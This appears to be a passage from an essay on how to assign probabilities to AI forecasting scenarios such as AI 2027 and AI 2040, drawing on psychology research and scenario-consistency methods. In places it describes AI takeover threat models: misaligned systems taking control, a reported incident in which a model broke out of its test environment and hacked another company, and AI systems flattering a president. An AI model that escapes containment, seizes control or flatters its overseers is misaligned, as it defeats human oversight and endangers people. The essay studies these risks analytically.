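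The next step is to multiply the probabilities of only the events that every path must include. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI systems take over AI research within the period, and a 70 percent chance that their ability then rises rapidly. The bad outcome can then happen in two ways. The systems might be misaligned and take control (60 percent), or they might obey a small group that keeps power for good (half of the remaining 40 percent, or 20 percent). Together these come to 80 percent. The class therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 percent. The full story, which also specifies months, companies and stolen files, would have a probability far below one in a thousand.

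All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the chance of misalignment is 10 percent, and a permanent seizure of power happens in 10 percent of the remaining cases, the same calculation gives 11 percent. The plot of *AI 2027* can't show which set of numbers is right.

This method needs two precautions. The first is to apply it to the opposite outcome as well, since many paths also lead to safety. For example, progress may stall, an early accident may frighten governments into acting, or alignment may turn out to be easy. Having many paths does not make an outcome likely if each path has very little probability. The second is to define the class in advance and keep it narrow enough that the prediction could turn out to be wrong. "AI causes serious trouble" is close to certain, so a scenario writer who falls back on that claim is no longer predicting anything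 of interest.

Plans are harder to defend in this way than warnings, because a disaster can happen by any one of several routes, while a plan needs all of its essential parts. A plan's chances therefore depend heavily on how few of its parts are essential. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, says in a comment quoted by TheZvi that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation, and that verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo describes other routes to much the same result in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it, which he thinks is both likelier and wiser. He also calls the researcher Tom Davidson's proposal to ban new data centres and let algorithms improve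 a very reasonable alternative.

All of this makes the class wider than the story. But Kokotajlo says that total research transparency, under which companies would publish everything that happens in their research data centres, is probably the least likely part of the plan. If strong transparency is essential, as Greenblatt's comment suggests, then dropping the other details raises the plan's probability only a little. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. If they are right, the class is a good deal more likely.

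### Why the most likely story is not the typical outcome

Kokotajlo and colleagues set *AI 2027* in roughly the year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, but a footnote says their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians are later partly because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. That averages 3.6 percentage points a year from 2028 to 2034 and 2.3 a year from 2035 to 2045. Because the chance per year falls as the dates get later, his most likely single year is probably well before his median.

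The way a story is written can widen the gap. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that *AI 2027* gave, at each point, a best guess at the most likely continuation. Suppose that the route to superintelligence has ten stages, and that each has a 60 percent chance of going smoothly and a 40 percent chance of a six-month delay. The best guess at every stage is that it goes smoothly, so the story contains no delays. That is the most likely single sequence, but its probability is only 0.6 percent. The median number of delays is four, so even an author who judged every stage correctly would write a story that runs two years ahead of the typical future.

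Choosing the most likely next step doesn't always produce the most likely whole story. Suppose a treaty has a 60 percent chance of failing and a 40 percent chance of passing. Three sequels are equally likely if it fails, but only one is possible if it passes. An author who picks the most likely step each time will write that the treaty fails and then add one of the three sequels, which gives a story with a probability of 20 percent. The story in which the treaty passes has a probability of 40 percent.

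These authors' medians have also moved. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median was 2027 when the team began writing, 2028 when they published and as late as 2030 towards the end of 2025. By August 2026 it was back to about 2028. So *AI 2027* was set in its lead author's median year when the team began writing it, but no longer was when it came out.

In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Kokotajlo says that this date is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and that his own estimate is earlier. The team also wanted its scenarios to cover different years because they are unsure of the timing. The 2040 date depends on governments adopting the plan, so it is not anyone's estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

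### The probabilities given for AI 2040

The various probabilities given for Plan A refer to different events. The lowest range for adoption, 3 to 15 percent, dates from publication. Friedman explains that it covers the estimates of individual authors, so it shows how much the authors disagree, not how unsure any one of them is. The most hopeful author thinks adoption is five times as likely as the least hopeful one does.

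The range of 5 to 20 percent comes from 80,000 Hours' written summary of its interview with Kokotajlo, recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026. The summary attributes the range to the authors and applies it to Plan A "or something like it". That covers more than Plan A itself, so the range could be higher even if nobody had changed their mind.

Kokotajlo does seem to have changed his probabilities. In the Lawfare interview on 3 August, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had raised the probability of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered that of Plan D, in which companies simply race, from 30 to 20 percent. Frazier attributed the changes to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo did not correct the figures.

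The other two figures assume that governments have adopted the plan. According to Friedman, the authors' own analysis puts the chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. The record of real treaties offers a separate check on that number. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15 percent of total catastrophe even under Plan A. The summary compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", which has about a 17 percent chance of death with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver.

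| Event | Condition | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt Plan A | None | 3–15 percent, by author | Friedman |
| Plan A or something like it happens | None | 5–20 percent | 80,000 Hours |
| Governments adopt Plan A (Kokotajlo's estimate) | None | 18 percent, up from 15 | Lawfare |
| The deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years | Adoption | About 48 percent | Friedman |
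| Total catastrophe | Adoption | About 15 percent | 80,000 Hours |

By the chain rule, the probability that a plan is adopted and leads to a given outcome is the probability of adoption multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the plan is adopted. Kokotajlo gives an 18 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. The probability that they adopt it and catastrophe follows anyway is therefore 0.18 × 0.15, or 2.7 percent. The probability that they adopt it and avoid catastrophe is 0.18 × 0.85, or about 15 percent. Humanity's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is higher, because things could also go well under another plan. Calculating it means multiplying each plan's probability by the chance of avoiding catastrophe under that plan, then adding the results.

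Multiplying the chance of adoption by the chance that the deal lasts is just as legitimate. Using 18 percent again for adoption, the probability that governments sign the deal and it is still in good order ten years later is 0.18 × 0.52, or about 9 percent. This is only a rough guide because it combines Kokotajlo's estimate with one from the team's analysis.

It is a mistake to multiply the last two rows of the table, the 52 percent chance that the deal lasts and the 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and conclude that the plan has a 44 percent chance of working. Both figures assume only that governments adopt the plan, so the 15 percent chance of catastrophe should already include catastrophes caused by the deal's collapse. Multiplying counts those failures twice. If the plan works whenever it avoids catastrophe, its chance of working is 85 percent. If the deal must also last, the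 chance depends on how far the two failures overlap. It is 52 percent if every catastrophe follows a collapse and 37 percent if none does. The 44 percent figure would be right only if a collapse made catastrophe neither more nor less likely, which hardly anyone believes.

Kokotajlo's own ranking of the dangers shows how easily they can overlap. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system they wrongly think is safe, and that the second most likely is a breakdown of the deal. Earlier in the interview, he described a case in which a new president who favours AI takes office, American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and they set their systems to improving themselves. Other countries have doubts, but not enough to destroy the data centres and wreck their own economies. The safety argument turns out to be wrong. Kokotajlo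 counts this as a misjudgement of safety, but someone else could reasonably count it as a collapse of the deal.

The two figures can also be checked against each other. If x is the chance of catastrophe after a collapse or serious impairment, and y is the chance when neither occurs, then

0.15 = 0.48x + 0.52y.

Even if a sound deal carried no risk, x could be no higher than 31 percent. Yet Kokotajlo thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under today's race conditions. So either a broken deal would leave the world much safer than it is now, or the two figures are inconsistent. He gives some reasons to expect a safer world. Scientists would understand AI better by then, and the plan has governments destroy the data centres built since the deal, so that nobody can race with them. "Seriously impaired" may also include many deals that keep working in a weakened form.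 But the figures may come from people who had different things in mind, in which case calculations that combine them mean little.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

Climate scientists had this argument about 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say how likely any of them was. The IPCC then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius by 2100.

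The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that a government would prepare very differently for 5.8 degrees of warming if that were as likely as 3 degrees than if it were a remote possibility. If the experts would not give probabilities, he argued, people who knew less would supply their own. Some would treat every scenario as equally likely, which makes the estimate of the risk of dangerous warming depend on which scenarios somebody happened to write, even though it sounds neutral.

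Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that year. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which affect one another and depend on choices people have not yet made. They feared that presenting expert guesses as probabilities would hide the uncertainty instead of expressing it.

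Schneider's worry about users proved justified. In 2011 climate modellers adopted a new set of four pathways, of which the highest, RCP8.5, came from the upper end of the published scenarios without climate policy. It had no probability attached, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated its effects as the expected ones. By 2020 researchers were arguing about how likely it was. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that it would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, arguing that it had matched total emissions up to then and was still useful for studying the decades up to 2050.

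A stated probability might not have prevented the confusion, because people who remember only a title will not remember a probability in a footnote. When Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about later medians to the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025, they were mostly repeating what had been in a footnote from the start.

Some climate scientists have since taken a third course, which Theodore Shepherd and colleagues described in 2018. They use "storylines", physically consistent accounts of how events unfolded or could unfold, and don't assign a probability to a storyline as a whole. A researcher might take the track of a past storm as given and ask how much more rain it dropped because the sea was warmer. Scientists know fairly well how much more water vapour warmer air can hold, about 7 percent per degree, but they know much less about whether warming changes the paths of storms.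 Taking the track as given lets them use what they know about water vapour without claiming to know how warming affects the track.

*AI 2040* has the same conditional form as climate storylines, but no well-tested law connects a pause in AI development to progress on alignment as physics connects temperature to water vapour. The "if" is uncertain in both cases, and the "then" is fairly secure only in the climate storylines. It is therefore reasonable to leave out the chance of adoption when asking what the plan would do, but readers still need probabilities for its effects, such as the 48 and 15 percent.

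Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about repeated observations applies even more strongly to AI than to emissions, since no society has been through a takeoff. But that is more a reason to distrust precise numbers than to give none. When authors' estimates differ fivefold, readers can see how much they disagree, which they couldn't learn from the word "unlikely". Their point about choices is stronger when the reader is the one choosing. A president deciding whether to adopt Plan A gains nothing from hearing that presidents have an 18 percent chance of adopting it, and might wrongly take that as a reason not to try.

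It is also hard to assign probabilities to the stories in an exploratory set. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its stories, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent, and it isn't clear what a probability for any one of them would mean. A department that needs probabilities can still ask for the probability of a class of futures that isn't tied to any one story, such as those in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030.

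Schneider's argument is strongest for predictive scenarios such as *AI 2027*, because their authors already have views about what is likely, and readers will guess at those views if the authors don't state them. Even for these scenarios, the useful probabilities are for classes of outcomes and for the links between events, since the probability of the exact story is close to zero whether its authors are right or wrong.

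## How stories distort the judgement of readers and authors

Adding an event to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes the story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested for this mistake in 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high, even though its scenario could happen only if the first group's did. The same thing happened with a question about oil, and with 245 students who estimated the probability of a flood.

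| Who judged | Outcome alone | Average | Outcome with a cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14 percent | Russia invades Poland and they suspend relations | 0.47 percent |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.22 percent | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.36 percent |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2 percent | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1 percent |

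Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the results don't show which group was further off. Reading about the invasion may have made a diplomatic crisis seem too likely, or the people who read only about the crisis may have rated it too low because they didn't think of a way it could start. The same doubt applies to anyone who gives catastrophe a higher chance after reading *AI 2027*, because the story may have misled them or shown them a route they had overlooked.

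The causal link between events seems to matter more than the amount of detail. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., whom a health survey had picked at random. Fifty-eight percent wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 percent when the heart attack was still Mr F.'s but the man over 55 was someone else, Mr G.

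Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another study, students read about a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. 23 percent ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50 percent did when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman say that a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if it would explain the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't the first thing that comes to mind. Scenario writers look for such motives, and a story about AI governance needs many of them.

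The best-known test of the conjunction fallacy describes a politically engaged woman called Linda, and most people think she is likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 people, found that paying for correct answers multiplied the odds of getting one by only 1.4. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a 2021 study reproduced the error for Linda but not for a similar problem about a man called James. Tversky and Kahneman also chose problems that would bring the error out, so their percentages don't show how often people make it elsewhere.

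### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this effect. In the first, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the event as well made no difference in either experiment. Psychologists use the term *simulation heuristic* for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine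 it.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. They also found that imagining an event could change what people did. About 47 percent of the householders they asked to picture themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who only heard about its benefits.

Derek Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers a reason. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily treat it as true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they look for and interpret evidence, and they give less consideration to the alternatives.

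Scenario writers do roughly this every working day, perhaps for months. The effect can last after the task ends. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites a study in which people were still more confident a week later in theories that the experimenters had asked them to explain. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes in a footnote that writing a scenario in painstaking detail may lead its writers to overestimate its likelihood.

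It is hard to say how strong the effect is for these authors. Most participants in the experiments were students who spent a few minutes on questions they had no firm views about. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought about AI timelines for years, and his median date moved later while his team was writing *AI 2027*. The simulation heuristic would have moved it earlier, if it had any effect, but he was also learning from events in those months.

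### What happens when people imagine several outcomes

A second story can undo the effect of the first. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and asked how risk-taking relates to success in the job. The evidence was evenly balanced. On a scale from 1 (a strongly negative relationship) to 13 (a strongly positive one), students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who first explained why risk-takers might do well averaged 10.1, and those who first explained why risk-takers might do badly averaged 5.9. Students who explained two different possibilities, in any combination or order, averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, close to the students who explained nothing.

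"There is no relationship" worked as well as "the relationship is negative", so the second explanation did not have to be the opposite of the first. Students also mentioned possibilities that they had not explained. In a later experiment in the same article, the alternative helped only if it seemed plausible. On this evidence, the two endings of *AI 2027* should help readers who would otherwise focus on extinction. They may help readers less in judging the dates, since both endings follow from the same rapid progress in 2026 and 2027.

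The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from experts for about two decades, found that imagining several futures can lead experts to overestimate their combined probability. He tested scenario exercises, which consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, by having his experts imagine many possible futures for a disintegrating Canada and for the Japanese economy (Econlib, 2006). *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The experts had raised the probability of each outcome they imagined without lowering the others to compensate. A CXO Advisory review of the book treats this as the danger of open-mindedness, the trait that otherwise distinguished Tetlock's best forecasters.

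The apparent contradiction between the two findings may come from how participants gave their answers. Hirt and Markman's students marked one point on a single scale, so they could not move towards one possibility without moving away from another. Tetlock's experts gave each outcome a separate number, so they could raise all the numbers at once.

Researchers who study business planning have found benefits as well. Paul Schoemaker (1993) reported that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing effects, in which describing the same options as gains or as losses changes people's choices. Both results are compatible with Tetlock's, since a civil servant who works through the five GO-Science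 futures might sensibly widen their range of dates for human-level AI and still overestimate the probability of each future.

### Fiction and opinions about policy

Scenario writers usually want to influence policy as well as readers' probability estimates, and the evidence on whether stories do this is mixed. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about such attacks, and about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, agreed with the story. More absorbed readers also noticed fewer false notes. Labelling the story as fact or as fiction made little difference. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption and had limited success in controlling it, so part of the link may be that people who already agree with a story become absorbed in it more easily.

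In three experiments, Jones and Paris (2018, *It's the End of the World and They Know It*) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. It did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could affect it, the effects critics of the genre usually fear.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied a question closer to AI governance, whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results for Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's opinions. Asking people about science fiction films just before asking about the weapons also made no significant difference in the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of these films were more opposed than others, and being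 asked about the films first strengthened their opposition.

This is only weak evidence that stories leave most people unmoved, because the survey tested a phrase and a reminder rather than having people read or watch a story. The heavy viewers had also chosen their own films, and whatever draws people to films about murderous machines might make them wary of real machines. A scenario such as *AI 2027* also differs from this material because it presents itself as a best guess and includes footnotes, which may lead readers to trust it more or to argue with it more.

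### Marcus's charge against AI 2027

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus argues that the story depends on narrative technique, not forecasting. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, identified the devices with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison. One device is to change the subject when a reader might ask how the system called Agent-3 works, by turning to the President, who has seen an early version of it in a briefing. Another is to shift from neutral to emotional language that makes the systems sound human. Marcus also complains that the scenario makes each of its five systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, more capable than the last without really explaining how anyone would build them. He compares the effect on readers to the Linda problem.

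The experiments support a good part of this. The President's worry that the AI systems may be flattering him is a plausible motive that few readers would have thought of, and a motive of that kind made the importer's guilt seem likelier. A smooth plot also hides how unsure its authors are. *AI 2027* has to pick a date for its superhuman programmer, but a review in Inference Magazine points to the wide estimates behind it. Eli Lifland's 80 percent range is two weeks to 18 months for one of the abilities the programmer needs, and one month to four years for making it cheap and fast enough.

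But a forecast may be sound even if it is presented in a way that can mislead readers. One way to test Marcus's charge is to set the narrative aside and check what other support the forecasts have. He does some of this himself, and finds a "thoughtful appendix" with a decent argument that superhuman programming could arrive in 2027, although only one of its three forecasts gives that even a 50 percent chance. His charge therefore seems overstated for the programming forecast, which has support outside the plot. It seems right about the decisions of the President and of OpenBrain, which have much less support, mainly the authors' judgement and what they learned from their tabletop exercises.

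Marcus also calculates his own probability for the dark ending. He supposes that it needs eight independent steps, gives each a 5 percent chance, and gets about 4 in 100 billion. The 5 percent is a guess, which he calls generous, and the calculation treats a late step as one that never happens. Elsewhere in the piece he says that a missed step would push back the whole timeline, which is a much milder conclusion. He adds that he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid, a comparison that readers will probably remember too.

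### Do vague arguments hide more?

The AI Futures Project defends stories on the grounds that abstract arguments can hide worse errors. An essayist can argue that America should beat China to artificial general intelligence, or that governments should retrain displaced workers as they did after earlier waves of automation, without working out what would happen next. Somebody who turns either proposal into a story has to decide what America does with its lead during the following year, or find the retrained workers jobs that AI systems can't also do.

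The project admits that authors may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over, and that perhaps the biggest risk is "anchoring too much" on a single scenario. Its answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions. It also asserts, with examples but no test, that writing a scenario reduces confusion more than abstract argument does.

Stories may well improve plans but make probability estimates worse. Tversky and Kahneman held a similar view, accepting that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but objecting to their use as the main way of assessing probabilities. One of their reasons, which applies directly to plans, was that people tend to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely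 ways, such as the plan failing. A reader of *AI 2040* follows the deal's success year by year, but the deal could fail in many ways, most of which look improbable individually. More scenarios would help if enough of them were about failure, but Tetlock's experts show what can go wrong when people then judge each one separately.

### Corrections and how well they work

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. The error rate was 31 percent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55, 25 percent among those asked about 100 men instead of percentages, and 11 percent with both changes. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine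 100 futures and ask in how many China steals a leading model, in how many the race stays close, and in how many both happen.

The improvement is unlikely to be the same on every question. Tversky and Kahneman tried arguments and bets on the Linda problem, with far less success. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making*, found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characteristics but not their errors about drawing poker chips. Judging a future president's behaviour is probably more like judging people's characteristics, though none of these experiments tested anything nearly so complicated.

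Readers can also write down a probability for the outcome before reading the story. If their estimate has doubled by the end, they can ask which argument justified the change. The support for this practice is indirect. Tetlock could compare his experts' estimates from before and after the exercise, which a reader who recorded no earlier estimate cannot do. The comparison shows only that the story changed the reader's estimate, not that the first estimate was right.

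Writing the opposite story has better support. Hirt and Markman's results favour it, as does an older experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), who asked people general-knowledge questions and had some of them write down reasons for and against the possible answers. Thinking of reasons against their chosen answer brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy, whereas thinking of reasons in favour did not help. These were short laboratory tasks, and the method can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten thoughts about how an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few alternatives. Someone writing a success story would do better to write one convincing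 story of failure than ten weak ones.

Correcting probabilities so that they sum to one can reduce their error whichever outcome happens. Suppose a reader gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. These add up to 1.3, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A standard measure of error is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the result (1 for the outcome that happens, 0 for the others). The correction reduces this error from 0.41 to 0.38 if the first outcome happens, from 0.81 to 0.78 if the second does, and from 1.01 to 0.98 if the third does. In general, with *k* outcomes and a total of *s*, subtracting (*s* − 1)/*k* from each probability reduces the error by (*s* − 1)²/*k* whatever happens, as long as no probability drops below zero.

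The gain in this example is small because the correction removes the inconsistency but not the reader's other mistakes. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* reports a much larger gain, a 61 percent fall in the average error of intelligence analysts' probabilities. But this figure includes the effect of combining several analysts' judgements after making each analyst's judgements consistent. The study also found no improvement in accuracy from a technique many intelligence agencies recommend, in which analysts set out competing hypotheses and check the evidence against each.

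The most realistic test examined training that combines several corrections. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, about real geopolitical events. Less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Collins's *Better forecasting* says that some forecasters learned to reason about probabilities and others to develop scenarios, and that the scenario lessons included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. The tournaments can't show how much that rule contributed by itself. Their questions were also about events that would soon be settled, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which is harder for somebody judging a story set in 2040.

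## Checking whether the parts of a scenario fit together

Readers can check whether the parts of a story set in 2040 fit together without waiting for 2040. Some contradictions are easy to catch by comparing passages. Dr Watson's war wound, for example, is in his shoulder in *A Study in Scarlet* and in his leg in *The Sign of the Four*. Contradictions in a story about AI governance are usually harder to see because they concern what people would have to do. A treaty may depend on inspection equipment that nobody in the story has built, or a company may obey a rule that would ruin it. Writers can look for such faults by questioning the story step by step, or by scoring how its parts affect one another and adding up the scores.

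### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, while planning what became *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project described scenario scrutiny, a step-by-step method. The writer writes down what happens once a policy is in force, then keeps asking what happens next. At each step, the writer also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If an actor could do better by acting differently, the story should show it doing so or explain why it doesn't.

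Suppose the United States fines any company that trains a model above a certain size. In the first draft of the scenario, the companies comply and progress slows. But a company might do better by training its model in another country, whose government would welcome the investment. The writer now has to add controls on chip exports or a deal with that government, and then ask whether anyone involved would do better by not going along with each addition.

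The project lists six weaknesses that this process can expose. One is the "applause light", a proposal that appeals to values nobody objects to but has no content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence may find, when they try to write the story, that they don't know who would build what. Another is reliance on a bad analogy, as in retraining schemes that treat AI like earlier automation.

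A proposal may also have consequences that nobody has examined. One example is the aim of reaching artificial general intelligence before China. The essayist Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks whether America would use a one-year lead to hack Chinese projects, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, sell China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth.

Optimistic assumptions are often about incentives. For example, two countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways out of an agreement to stop, and a writer can easily forget to account for this. The project suggests testing for such assumptions with questions like "What if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator?" or "What if slower progress gives China time to make its own chips?"

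A policy can also fail to address the main problem. The project's example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is using Agent-4, a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be misaligned, while its Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control, or shut it down and lose its lead. Liability might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it hardly affects that choice. The project accepts that the law could still be useful in other futures, such as one where the main danger is misuse and the courts still work afterwards. For modest policies like this, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters, then asking how much the writer had to change the expected future to make it matter.

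The example of the last weakness, inconsistency, comes from the project's own drafting. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. They say this also changed what they want governments to do now.

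This shows the method's value, since an essay could have recommended a verified pause without anyone noticing the gap. But the gap was easy to fix, because an author can resolve almost any inconsistency by writing the missing item into an earlier chapter. The author then has to ask who would pay for it at that point in the story and whether it would be ready in time.

### What passing the test proves

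According to the project, every plan for advanced AI should pass this test, but passing is not enough. A building firm bidding for a contract has to submit a blueprint and structural calculations, but a sound blueprint alone doesn't win the contract. Failing the test is more informative. By the project's account, it is "a big red flag" if a policy's author cannot write a plausible story in which the policy solves the hard problems.

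Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of further work that appeared the day after *AI 2040*, complains that nobody has publicly worked through rival plans in nearly as much depth, and that they are therefore more likely to contain hidden contradictions. That seems fair, but it doesn't mean the rivals are worse. A plan nobody has examined may have fewer faults than one whose authors have found and fixed several.

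Plan A still had problems after this work. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", a large stock of computing power that the rules keep away from research on more capable AI. If the rules broke down, companies could quickly redirect it to that research. Asking the equilibrium question should reveal unused opportunities like this one. Larsen would like a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms.

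A finished story can make its author overconfident and doesn't show which details matter. In *AI 2040*, the countries in the deal resume building more capable systems in January 2030, once they are confident that they can deal with the theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained AI system. Larsen explains that the date is not essential, because the countries could stay paused for longer. The plan does depend, to some extent, on their eventually being able to agree on whether such theft is preventable, but a reader of the story is more likely to remember the date.

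### When governments ignore their incentives

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that the equilibrium question is useless for a government like Donald Trump's. The commenter cited tariffs and incoherent export controls, which seemed to come from ego or whim rather than the interests of the nation or any large group. The commenter was sure that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy would change a great deal, even though the country's incentives would stay roughly the same.

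A member of the project replied that the question is a "sanity check" for plans and does not assume that the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves contrary to its incentives, that is a weakness, but not necessarily a fatal one. The plan's author could argue that the president will probably be irrational in the way the plan requires. The original post also allows for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, as long as the writer explains why.

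The reply deals with plans that need somebody to be irrational. It doesn't deal with plans that need everybody to be rational, which is the greater worry for a treaty that has to survive several presidents. A writer who takes the objection seriously would run the story twice, once with leaders who follow their incentives and once with a leader who tears up a deal that benefits both sides. (A tabletop exercise can supply some of this, since its players don't always do what the author expects.)

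Another reader pointed out that a pause requires authority as well as willingness. Somebody in the story must have the authority to order the pause, check it and enforce it. The project's definition covers this under "constraints", but a writer can easily say "the government halts the project" without saying which official could do so, or under what law.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

Questioning a story one step at a time becomes difficult when everything in it affects everything else. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, gives a sense of the scale. Ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, and if each factor has three possible outcomes there are about 59,000 combinations. Nobody can hold that many in mind. Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance analysis in 2001 for a study of European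 electricity markets and published it in 2006. It works as follows:

1. List the factors that matter, and the possible states of each.
2. Score how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3.
3. Choose a combination, with one state for every factor. For each state of each factor, add up the scores it receives from the chosen states of the other factors.
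4. Keep the combination only if every factor is in the state with the highest total. Ties are allowed.
5. Repeat for all the other combinations.

In symbols, let *z* be a combination, *zᵢ* the state of factor *i* in it, and *C*(*zᵢ*, *l*) the effect of that state on state *l* of factor *j*. The total for state *l* is

*T*(*l*) = the sum of *C*(*zᵢ*, *l*) over every factor *i* other than *j*,

and the combination is consistent if *T*(*zⱼ*) ≥ *T*(*l*) for every factor *j* and every state *l* of that factor.

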